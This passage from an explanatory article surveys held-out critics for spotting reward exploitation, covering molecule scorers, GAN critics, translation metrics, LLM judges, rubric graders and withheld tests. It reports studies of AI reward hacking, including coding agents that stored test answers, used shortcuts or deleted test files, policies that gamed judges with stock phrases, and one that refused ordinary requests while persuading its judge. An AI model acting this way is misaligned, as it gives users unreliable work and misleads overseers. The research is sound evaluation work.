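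The scoring models predicted whether a molecule would act on one of three proteins: EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2. Each was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and a molecule's score was the share of trees that voted "active". Renz and colleagues divided the known molecules for each protein into two halves with equal proportions of active ones, and trained three forests:

| Score | Training data | Random seed | Role |
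|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation score | First half | First | The generator tries to raise it |
| Model control score | First half | Different | Held out; detects quirks of one particular forest |
| Data control score | Second half | Not needed for the comparison | Held out; detects quirks of the first half of the data |

The model control separates two sources of error that Bai and colleagues' design combines. Both control scores should lag behind the optimisation score if the generator exploits randomness in how one forest was grown. If it instead exploits which molecules happened to be in the first half of the data, only the data control score should lag, and the model control score should follow the optimisation score.

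Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of generator ten times for each protein. One mutated and recombined molecules, another was a neural network that wrote them as strings of characters, and the third searched a numerical representation of possible molecules. The optimisation score rose faster than both control scores throughout. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the data control score fell further behind than the model control score, so the choice of data mattered more than the random seed. The data control score sometimes stalled or fell while the optimisation score was still rising. Bai and colleagues do not report this for their held-out reward models.

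Renz and colleagues recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that the data used to train the control model are then unavailable to improve the optimisation model. This is a serious loss with so few molecules. The EGFR set had 842, of which only 40 were active, so each half had about 20 active examples.

#### The objection that the critics never agreed

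Langevin and colleagues argue that the gap need not come from exploitation, because the models might already have disagreed about high-scoring molecules. To check, they set aside 10% of each dataset before training any of the forests, added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and compared the models' scores.

The forests gave different scores even to molecules that no generator had produced. Among those with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, the top-scoring of these molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. A generator that found more molecules like these would produce a large gap between the two scores without exploiting anything new.

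Langevin and colleagues then estimated the gap to expect at each stage of a run. They divided the range of optimisation scores into 25 bins. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores at random from untouched molecules in the same bin. These draws gave an interval that should contain 95% of control scores if the generator had changed nothing. The control scores in the runs never fell below that interval.

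Renz and colleagues had also found that generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second, which looked like a sign of exploitation. For EGFR and DRD2, Langevin and colleagues found the same bias in the top-scoring 5% of untouched molecules, so the bias could arise without exploitation.

Finally, they repeated the optimisation in two cases where the models' scores already agreed before it began. For a new protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but used more trees and required at least three molecules at the end of every branch, which makes a forest less sensitive to single examples. In both cases the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout.

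These reruns are weaker evidence than the interval test. Pairing the ALDH1 molecules made the two halves near-copies of each other, so the forests probably shared more of their errors. Shared errors shrink the gap whether or not the generator exploits them. The JAK2 rerun avoids that problem, but Langevin and colleagues also changed the generators' starting molecules in both reruns, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from that change.

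Close agreement did not mean that the molecules were good. On ALDH1, the neural network produced structures with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no medicinal chemist would want. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this. They have shown that the original gap does not prove exploitation, but they say that their results don't rule it out.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, still lists reward exploitation as a risk whenever a generator optimises a predicted property. It recommends building basic chemical constraints into the reward, including filters for undesirable substructures.

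### Measuring disagreement before optimisation

Langevin and colleagues' objection applies to any held-out critic, and developers can test it with outputs from the untuned policy. They need to compare the critics on the untuned outputs that the training critic scored highly. Over all untuned outputs the critics' errors largely cancel, so the average gap may be near zero even if the critics disagree strongly about the few that scored highest.

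Let $g_0(a)$ be the average of A's score minus B's score over untuned outputs that A scored $a$. Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of tuned outputs at checkpoint $t$ that A scored $a$. If tuning has not changed how the two critics' scores are related, the gap at that checkpoint should be

$$\text{expected gap}_t=\sum_a p_t(a)\,g_0(a)$$

Subtracting this from the observed gap leaves an excess that the earlier disagreement cannot explain. Here is an illustration for the writing assistant:

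| A's mark | Share of tuned letters | Gap on untuned letters with that mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 30% | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| **Expected gap** | | | **0.87** |

If the observed gap is 0.9, the critics disagree about the tuned letters no more than they did about untuned letters with the same marks. If the gap is 1.6, about 0.7 larger, B gives a tuned letter a lower mark than an untuned one that A marked equally high, so tuning has probably introduced something that A overrates or B underrates.

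The untuned outputs must be new to both critics, because a critic may score its own training examples unusually confidently. Enough of them must also have high scores, which is difficult because tuning is supposed to produce scores that the untuned policy rarely reaches. For EGFR, no untouched molecules had an optimisation score above about 0.6, so they give no baseline for generated molecules that scored higher. Developers can extend the range by drawing many more untuned outputs, but the trend may not continue beyond it.

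#### A zero excess does not mean an accurate score

In the normal model with independent errors and equal variances, the best of 100 letters has an expected gap of 1.77. An untuned letter that happens to score 3.55 has the same expected gap, so the excess is zero even though the score is inflated by 1.77.

In best-of-n generally, the developers choose by A's score alone, so the winning letter is no different on average from any other letter with the same prompt and the same score from A. The excess is zero whatever errors the critics make. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw best-of-n pass the Goodhart turn. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would also produce zero excess if it reached its theoretical optimum, which raises or lowers the probability of each output according to A's score alone. Real training only approximates that optimum, so an excess can appear.

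Langevin and colleagues' control therefore helps to find the cause of a gap, but a gap is a reason for doubt whatever its cause. Even if unoptimised molecules with an optimisation score of 0.55 have a data control score below 0.2, chemists should doubt a generated molecule with the same scores. A large gap before any tuning means the developers need more data or a less erratic training critic. If the gap widens during tuning, they should look at what has changed in the outputs and consider going back to an earlier checkpoint.

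Bai and colleagues' two reward models gave similar scores early in training, which is some evidence that the models did not start far apart. But a barely tuned policy mostly writes ordinary responses, so this agreement may not extend to highly rated ones. The control would require both models' scores for responses from the untuned policy that the training model rated as highly as those from the end of the run.

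### An independent critic for image generators

In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images while a critic learns to tell them from real ones. The critic keeps learning as the generator changes, unlike the fixed reward models above. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) added a second critic that the generator never learned from.

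They used a version of the method called the Wasserstein GAN. The critic $f$ learns to give real images high values and generated images low ones, and the difference between the averages estimates how far apart the two kinds of image are:

$$\hat W=\text{average } f(\text{real images})-\text{average } f(\text{generated images})$$

A limit on the critic's weights stops it from widening the difference just by scaling up its values. The generator tries to make the distance small. The independent critic used real images from a validation set that played no part in training the generator. Danihelka and colleagues gave it the same architecture and weight limits in every experiment, so that its distances were comparable between generators.

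The main test used small photographs of celebrities' faces. The independent critic correctly ranked three generators trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the real training images as probable as possible. By its scores, the deepest network came closest to the validation images. For generators trained against a critic, its scores differed little between the shallowest and the deepest network, and Danihelka and colleagues concluded that the training critic strongly affects the result.

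The independent critic then scored the generators' training images and a separate set of test images, neither of which it had been trained on. If the generators had learned what faces look like in general, the generated images should have been equally far from both sets. They were much closer to the training images, which shows that the generators had overfitted. Because the same critic scored both sets, this comparison measures overfitting to the data, not inflation of the training critic's score.

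The distance the independent critic measures between generated and validation images is closer to an ordinary held-out score. Danihelka and colleagues report that generators can gradually get worse on this measure during training, and warn that looking at samples can then be misleading.

Danihelka and colleagues used a generator for which they could calculate the exact probability density of any image, and this exposed a failure that critics of this type had not prevented. The generators trained against a critic produced more coherent faces, but they gave real validation faces lower densities than a model that treats every possible image as equally likely. They had concentrated almost all their probability on a very thin slice of the possible images. The researchers suggest that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect the excessive correlations between pixels. A second critic with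 the same architecture may well miss them too.

### Metric interference in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have compared held-out critics with people more directly. Their critics are automatic metrics. Neural metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are networks trained to predict translation quality. Lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

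A common way to optimise against a metric is **minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding**. The system generates many translations of a sentence, uses the metric to score each one against all the others as references, and keeps the one with the best average score. This is a form of best-of-n. The usual alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next token at each step. Developers who decoded towards one metric often evaluated the result with another, assuming this avoided the bias towards the metric they had optimised.

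Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested that assumption. They drew 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model that is now several generations old, for 14 language pairs. The average scores for decoding towards MetricX were:

| Metric | Type | Greedy | Decoded towards MetricX | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
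| MetricX (lower is better) | Neural, training critic | 1.58 | 0.66 | Better |
| XCOMET-XXL | Neural, held out | 82.3 | 85.5 | Better |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | Neural, held out | 76.8 | 79.0 | Better |
| COMET22 | Neural, held out | 85.2 | 84.9 | Worse |
| BLEURT | Neural, held out | 77.3 | 76.6 | Worse |
| chrF | Lexical, held out | 57.2 | 50.3 | Worse |
| Sentence-level BLEU | Lexical, held out | 26.4 | 18.1 | Worse |

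Because the answer depended on which held-out metric was used, Kovacs and colleagues paid people to mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Decoding towards a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In some cases, people rated it significantly worse even though held-out neural metrics scored it significantly higher.

Chinese to English with MetricX was one such case. The average error score, where lower is better, rose from 3.56 to 3.90 for news, from 2.28 to 2.93 for user reviews and from 1.70 to 2.60 for manuals. Only one person rated each translation, so the individual figures are uncertain, but all three moved in the same direction.

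One example shows that a held-out metric can miss the same error as the metric used for selection. In the Chinese source, a seller had not yet shipped an item and could send it that afternoon. In the fluent translation selected using MetricX, the seller did not have the item in stock, and the human rater gave it 10 error points for inaccuracy. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect score. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation, so checking with either would have exposed the error.

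Kovacs and colleagues found that decoding towards one metric often made translations more fluent but less accurate. They suggest that people preferred MBR translations in earlier studies because MBR made them more fluent, whereas modern language models are already fluent without it.

The lexical metrics correctly indicated that MetricX decoding had not improved the translations, but they are still not good held-out critics, because they penalise any rewording that moves away from the reference, even if it is accurate. On the Chinese-to-English translations, chrF had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for the neural metric XCOMET-XL. A held-out critic needs to be both accurate and different from the metric being optimised, and in translation these requirements conflict.

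#### How far the distortion spreads

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem **metric interference**, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The paper compares a strong form, MBR decoding, with a weaker one that uses a metric only to select the training data.

For the weaker form, they trained a two-billion-parameter model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by one of three neural metrics. On English to Chinese, filtering scored higher than random selection on nearly all the metrics. Data selected by CometKiwi, for instance, raised the chrF score from 24.4 to 26.6. But each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. The held-out metrics could therefore support the claim that filtering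 helps, but could not show which filter was best.

MBR decoding, with 20 candidates from a stronger translation model, produced more disagreement between the metrics. In one language direction, decoding towards COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. In the other three, decoding towards COMET also raised BLEURT, and decoding towards BLEURT also raised COMET. Two language-model judges also favoured the translations they had helped to select.

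Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual translations. As a baseline without optimisation towards either metric, they measured how COMET and chrF scores changed between a small and a large version of the same translation model, both with greedy decoding. The two metrics agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When the comparison was instead between greedy decoding and decoding towards COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and about a third of translations improved on COMET but got worse on chrF. Translations whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

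This comparison resembles the pre-optimisation control but tests something different. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET changes among translations with the same chrF change. Selecting translations by COMET raises COMET scores in such a comparison even if COMET has only random errors. A test for exploitation has to compare chrF scores among translations with the same COMET score, because selection alone doesn't change those chrF scores. The result is therefore good evidence that COMET scores were inflated, but it doesn't show that decoding found a new kind of flaw.

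Decoding towards BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than decoding towards COMET did, as the gap formula predicts if the two neural metrics share part of their error. COMET also overrated the system that had used it when the comparison was with human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from 2024 instead of chrF.

Their proposed remedy, MINTADJUST, uses several held-out metrics at once. It learns to predict the interfering metric's score from the other metrics, using translations from systems that the interfering metric did not influence. It then replaces an optimised translation's inflated score with a prediction of what the score would have been without the optimisation. On the 2024 data, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs, especially among high-quality systems. It needs no human ratings, so it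 cannot correct an error that all the metrics share.

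## Held-out judges and hidden tests for language models

Many developers now use a language model with written marking instructions as the training critic, and for code they usually use a suite of tests. Neither needs training of its own, so a held-out critic is easy to add. Developers can have another model mark the same outputs, or hold back some of the tests.

### Revising outputs and instructions to please a judge

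A judge's scores can drift away from quality even when nobody updates a model's weights. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that when a language model evaluated and revised its own essays, its scores diverged from people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) cites that work and studies a similar loop on a task with reference answers, converting images of tables into HTML.

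Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version of each table. The same model then acted as judge, comparing this version with the picture, giving it a mark out of 100 and listing its errors. It used the list to revise the table, and repeated the cycle for a total of seven revisions. The held-out evaluator was TEDS, a formula that scores a table from 0 to 1 by comparing its structure and contents with a reference copy. The model never saw the reference copies.

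On 476 tables from company reports, the average TEDS score fell from 0.792 to 0.772. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% improved. On 272 tables from a wider mix of documents, the average hardly changed.

A control experiment suggests that something other than overoptimisation against the judge caused the fall. Kim repeated the loop without the judge's feedback, telling the model only to improve the table. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, quality fell by the same amount. The model tended to damage correct structure whenever it was told to revise a table. In another test without feedback, telling the model to preserve the structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it cut the share of company tables with severe damage from 3.6% to 0.8%. Developers who see a held-out score fall could run the same control to check whether the score also falls without the training critic.

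The judge was also poor at choosing between versions. When Kim kept the highest-scoring of the eight versions of each company table, the chosen version was on average 0.006 worse than the first, even though ties went to the earlier version. The best available version was 0.019 better than the first. The judge gave the same mark to both versions in 49% of the pairs that differed. Judges from the GPT and Claude families, which rescored between 75 and 143 of the tables, also picked versions that were worse on average than the first. A held-out judge would therefore have been little help here, and it was the reference copies that showed the damage.

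No people rated the tables, and some of the disagreement is about conventions. For example, the reference copies put a section label in an ordinary cell, while the judge favoured a merged heading across the whole table. A reader might be happy with either.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a clearer case of gaming, in agents that review contracts for compliance. A language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its marks from a judge, which decided whether the agent's explanation of a faulty clause matched a human reviewer's. The rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases full of words the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi says the agent became no more precise at finding defects, but gives no figure for this. The compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, so the size of the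 jump is uncertain.

Wahi also set aside test cases, but the same judge marked them. They could therefore reveal overfitting but not gaming of the judge. On a suite of 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the other 19. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalises, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

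### Training on a cheap reward

Updating the weights can produce the same divergence. Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models by self-play on school mathematics problems, with a judge that had no answer key. The judge passed more of their solutions as training went on, but their accuracy against the answer key stayed flat. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the errors also transferred to judges from other model families, so another judge might have missed the problem.

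Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended only on the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. A held-out judge with 235 billion parameters used a ten-point scale to compare each model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

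As the smallest model's reward rose, the judge's ratings of its responses fell, ending 0.98 points lower on average than before reinforcement learning. The judge classed 42.6% of the responses as exploiting the reward. For the largest model this share was 18.3%, but the judge still rated 54.9% of its responses worse than before. When the reward also depended on keywords from a reference answer, the average rating improved at every model size.

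The judge stood in for human annotators and belonged to the same model family as the policies, so it may have missed faults it shared with them. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used questions about charts, where they could check answers for correctness. They rewarded a two-billion-parameter model only for the format of its answers. Its reward grew 4.7-fold and its accuracy grew 1.1-fold, while the held-out judge's ratings fell.

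The accuracy figure and the judge's ratings may both be right. Yao and colleagues found a case where the model answered correctly but supported its answer with invented details of the chart. Those details would lower a judge's rating but not the accuracy. Whether a run has passed the Goodhart turn can therefore depend on whether developers want sound explanations as well as correct answers.

### Graders and panels with a shared rubric

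A **rubric** is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If two graders use the same rubric, developers can see which criteria the graders disagree on.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a held-out critic to study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, as they trained it to answer medical and science questions. The training grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out critic was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

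Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at answers to 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Their **exploitation rate** is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. They also had judges compare the tuned and original models' answers without a rubric, on a seven-point scale:

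| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

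When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the training reward climbed steeply, while the reward from the panel's marks rose much less and then levelled off. The two rewards stayed close together when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, exploitation grew in policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters just as it had in the smaller policy.

A rising exploitation rate does not by itself mean that the policy is exploiting more errors. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because fewer real improvements are left to make. The two reward curves are better evidence, as are the medical policies' results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The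 policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Human graders confirmed part of this. They agreed with each panel member about individual criteria roughly as well as they agreed with one another. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the curves would vary between runs.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug's dose when the criterion asked for the dose and the side effects. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Since such different models made the same kinds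 of mistakes, the panel may have some of these weaknesses too, and the researchers do not rule this out.

#### A stopping signal without a panel

Because the panel was expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no other critic. At each checkpoint they gave the policy the rubric, drew ten answers to each prompt, and calculated how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. A small difference means the policy answers much the same way with or without the rubric.

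In each of the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's reward kept climbing until the end or almost the end. The measure could save money on panels, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric because it compares the policy with its own behaviour under that rubric.

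#### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained on the stronger grader. When given the rubric, three judge models preferred the tuned version on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They then rated the tuned answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

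About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This resembles the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which gave up what its designers had not rewarded, although the evidence here is only correlational. A panel that grades with the training rubric misses whatever the rubric omits, however capable its members are.

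The judges that preferred the original model were language models. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that such judges usually favour long, fluent answers. Here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias does not explain the result.

Rubric training can also pass this kind of check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from different model families, neither of which saw the rubric. They scored systems trained with a rubric reward higher than systems rewarded only for retrieval (0.755 against 0.743 in one setting and 0.762 against 0.753 in another). The gains are small, and no human evaluation confirmed them. The judges' steady disagreement rate of about 12% shows only that they are not identical, though the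 paper treats it as evidence that they score independently.

#### Biases that grow during training

When developers track how the gap between two judges changes, the judges' constant biases cancel, as in Kaplan's before-and-after comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this gap by grading answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

However, the effect of a bias can grow even if the judge never changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as growth in the total effect of the judge's biases during training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that raised their scores by claiming that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The judge's bias towards such claims existed from the start, but it affected more answers as the policies made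 the claims more often. The researchers regraded the suspect answers under instructions not to reward such claims alone. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full rubric marks on 41.2% of prompts. The rubric score could no longer separate those answers, so another critic would have to detect any remaining differences in quality.

### A policy that persuaded the held-out judge

Sometimes both judges' scores rise and the outputs are still bad. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge to score training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges. They then used the Qwen3 judges as critics to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and used the gold judge to score the chat models' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

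Some of the training judges gave a mark without reasoning first. Most policies trained with these judges eventually received the highest mark, 9, from their training judge, while the gold judge's marks rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With judges that reasoned before marking, the gold judge's scores kept rising, especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded the judge the refusal was right. Developers who saw only the two curves would have concluded that training was working. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but it still gave the outputs high marks.

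A third judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to detect the problem, although it had played no part in the training and compared pairs of answers to a different set of prompts. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred the model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The gold judge was not fully independent, because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its marks. When Liu and colleagues left out the written reasoning, the gold judge's scores stayed low and only the training judge's rose. This suggests that copying the gold judge's reasoning helped the policies find outputs that fooled it. This copying does not explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, so the judges may already have shared the weakness.

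### Tests that the programmer never sees

A test suite is a critic of programs. The tests an agent can run while it works are the training critic, and the withheld tests are the held-out critic. Suppose a problem has 30 tests and the agent can see 21 of them. A program that only stores the 21 expected answers would pass every visible test but probably fail most of the other nine. The difference between the two pass rates is the gap, like the difference between two judges' scores.

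Withheld tests work because an answer stored for one test is no use on another. The program stays the same and only the tests change, so withheld tests act as a second critic rather than as new prompts for the same one. But tests from the same suite are likely to have the same blind spots, much as two reward models trained on a random split of the same comparisons have the same omissions.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this kind of cheating on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the visible tests, their expected answers and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. They did not train the agents, so the only optimisation was whatever an agent did in ten minutes to make the tests pass.

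For nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. On the other 145, the results for three companies' coding agents were:

| Outcome | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
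| Shortcut that works only on some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The deletions came after the tests had passed and were probably an attempt to tidy up. On the nine faulty problems, the agents stored answers in two to four cases each, partly because some of those problems are almost impossible to pass honestly.

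These models date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a common set of tools. They found no significant trend in cheating over time, but in those runs they used only a language-model judge to detect cheating, not withheld tests.

#### Programs that passed everything

Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one withheld test. Seven cheated and three used shortcuts. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so failing a withheld test does not prove cheating.

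Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and withheld test without solving the problem in general. A typical shortcut in the study solved small inputs properly and gave a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify these programs as misaligned behaviour and not strictly as reward hacking, since a shortcut may be the agent's best effort. But the user still gets an unreliable program. On the nine faulty problems, each agent also produced one program that passed every test but that the researchers classed as a reward hack.

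Withheld tests can miss a shortcut that works on most inputs. If a program gives the right answer on a share $p$ of inputs, and the tests are independent random inputs, it passes all $h$ withheld tests with probability $p^h$. A program that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten tests, and one that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance. With 100 tests, the second program's chance falls to 37%. More tests help only if they include inputs on which the shortcut fails.

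Cheating programs can also fail the visible tests. Claude Code wrote programs with stored answers for three of the 145 sound problems, and two of those programs failed visible tests. Anyone who checked only the programs that passed would have missed both.

#### Judges as detectors

Gabor and colleagues also gave language models the problem and the finished program and asked whether the program was cheating. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of cheating. On the nine faulty problems, it wrongly flagged two programs and missed two cases. The withheld tests added very little to what the judges had found.

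This comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases among 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. People reviewed the programs that a detector had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the true number of misses could be higher. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that ImpossibleBench, another coding benchmark, found that judges did substantially worse on larger software projects.

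Tests and judges can also give different rates of cheating. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 on in-house coding tasks, the withheld tests indicated cheating in 5% of cases and a classifier flagged 14%. The tests check only what a program does, while a judge that reads the code can flag a shortcut that happens to work.

Withheld tests are useless if the agent can find them. In Wahi's early experiments, agents found files containing the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract suite. Without file access, the pass rate was 68.1%. One faulty case revealed that the agents had used the files, because its expected answer treated a harmless full stop as a fatal breach of the rules, and no honest review would have done so. Wahi now adds impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

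### One training run, several verdicts

Even for problems with a known answer, measured accuracy can depend on how developers generate and score the solutions. In a small 2026 experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on 100 school mathematics problems. In one run, the reward treated the last number in a solution as the model's answer. By that rule, accuracy on randomly sampled solutions rose from 26.5% before training to 32.5% after. But accuracy fell from 46% to 32% when the model always chose the most probable next token and a separate language model identified its final answers.

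Most of this reversal came from how the model generated its solutions, because the untrained model already did much better when it always chose the most probable token. The experiment used one random seed, and the fall from 46% to 32% is only seven problems out of 50, so it may be due to chance. The result was clearer in a run that rewarded only the required answer format, where correct formatting rose from 44% to 100% while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

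### Choosing between judges, tests and people

| Held-out critic | Cost | Coverage | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Moderate; grows with each checkpoint and each extra judge | Any kind of output, in large numbers | Fluent failures, omissions in a shared rubric, text written to persuade a judge |
| Withheld tests | Low once someone has written them | Only behaviour that a test can check | Shortcuts that work on most inputs, tampering that leaves a correct program |
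| Human raters | High | Any kind of output, but usually small samples | Subtle factual errors, invented sources, faults hidden by good presentation |

The cost of using judges adds up. In Mahmoud and colleagues' design, evaluating one checkpoint requires three frontier models to grade 300 answers. Hidden tests are usually cheaper, and text addressed to a judge has no effect on them, but they can't grade an essay or a medical explanation.

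Judges are especially prone to accept a failed task that the agent describes well. Quinn and colleagues tested a judge on customer-service agents whose success they could verify from a database. With general marking instructions, the judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. With a rubric the researchers had developed from attempts with known outcomes, it passed 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts. Kim cites evidence that factual errors, invented citations and formatting can sway both people and language models.

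Gabor and colleagues suggest running withheld tests first and sending only suspicious programs to a judge. This saves money if developers are looking for stored answers, but programs with shortcuts that pass every test would never reach the judge. Developers who care about those shortcuts should also send the judge a sample of the programs that passed. For writing and advice, which have no tests to withhold, people should read some of the outputs even while both judges' scores are rising.

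## When the two critics share the same errors

If both critics overrate outputs with the same fault, tuning can raise both scores while the outputs get worse. If the critics share only part of the error, the held-out critic's score eventually falls, but quality may have been falling for a long time by then.

### How partial sharing delays the alarm

Take again the letters whose quality was $x-x^2/8$, where $x$ is the amount of detail. Critic A's score was $x$, so it ignored the cost of clutter, $x^2/8$. Suppose that critic B counts half of that cost and gives each letter $x-x^2/16$:

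| Detail, x | A's score | B's score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.75 | −2.5 |

Quality peaks at $x=4$, but B's score keeps rising until $x=8$, where quality has already returned to zero. Developers would probably notice the problem even later, because B's score falls slowly just after its peak. At $x=10$ it has dropped by only 0.25, and the letters are already worse than letters with no detail.

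The delay depends on how much of the error the critics share. If B overlooks a share $s$ of the cost, its score is $x-(1-s)x^2/8$. The slope is $1-(1-s)x/4$, so the score peaks at

$$x=\frac{4}{1-s}$$

When B misses a quarter of the cost, its score peaks at about 5.3, where quality is 1.78 and the developers have lost little. When it misses three quarters, its score peaks at 16, where quality is −16. If it misses the whole cost, its score never falls.

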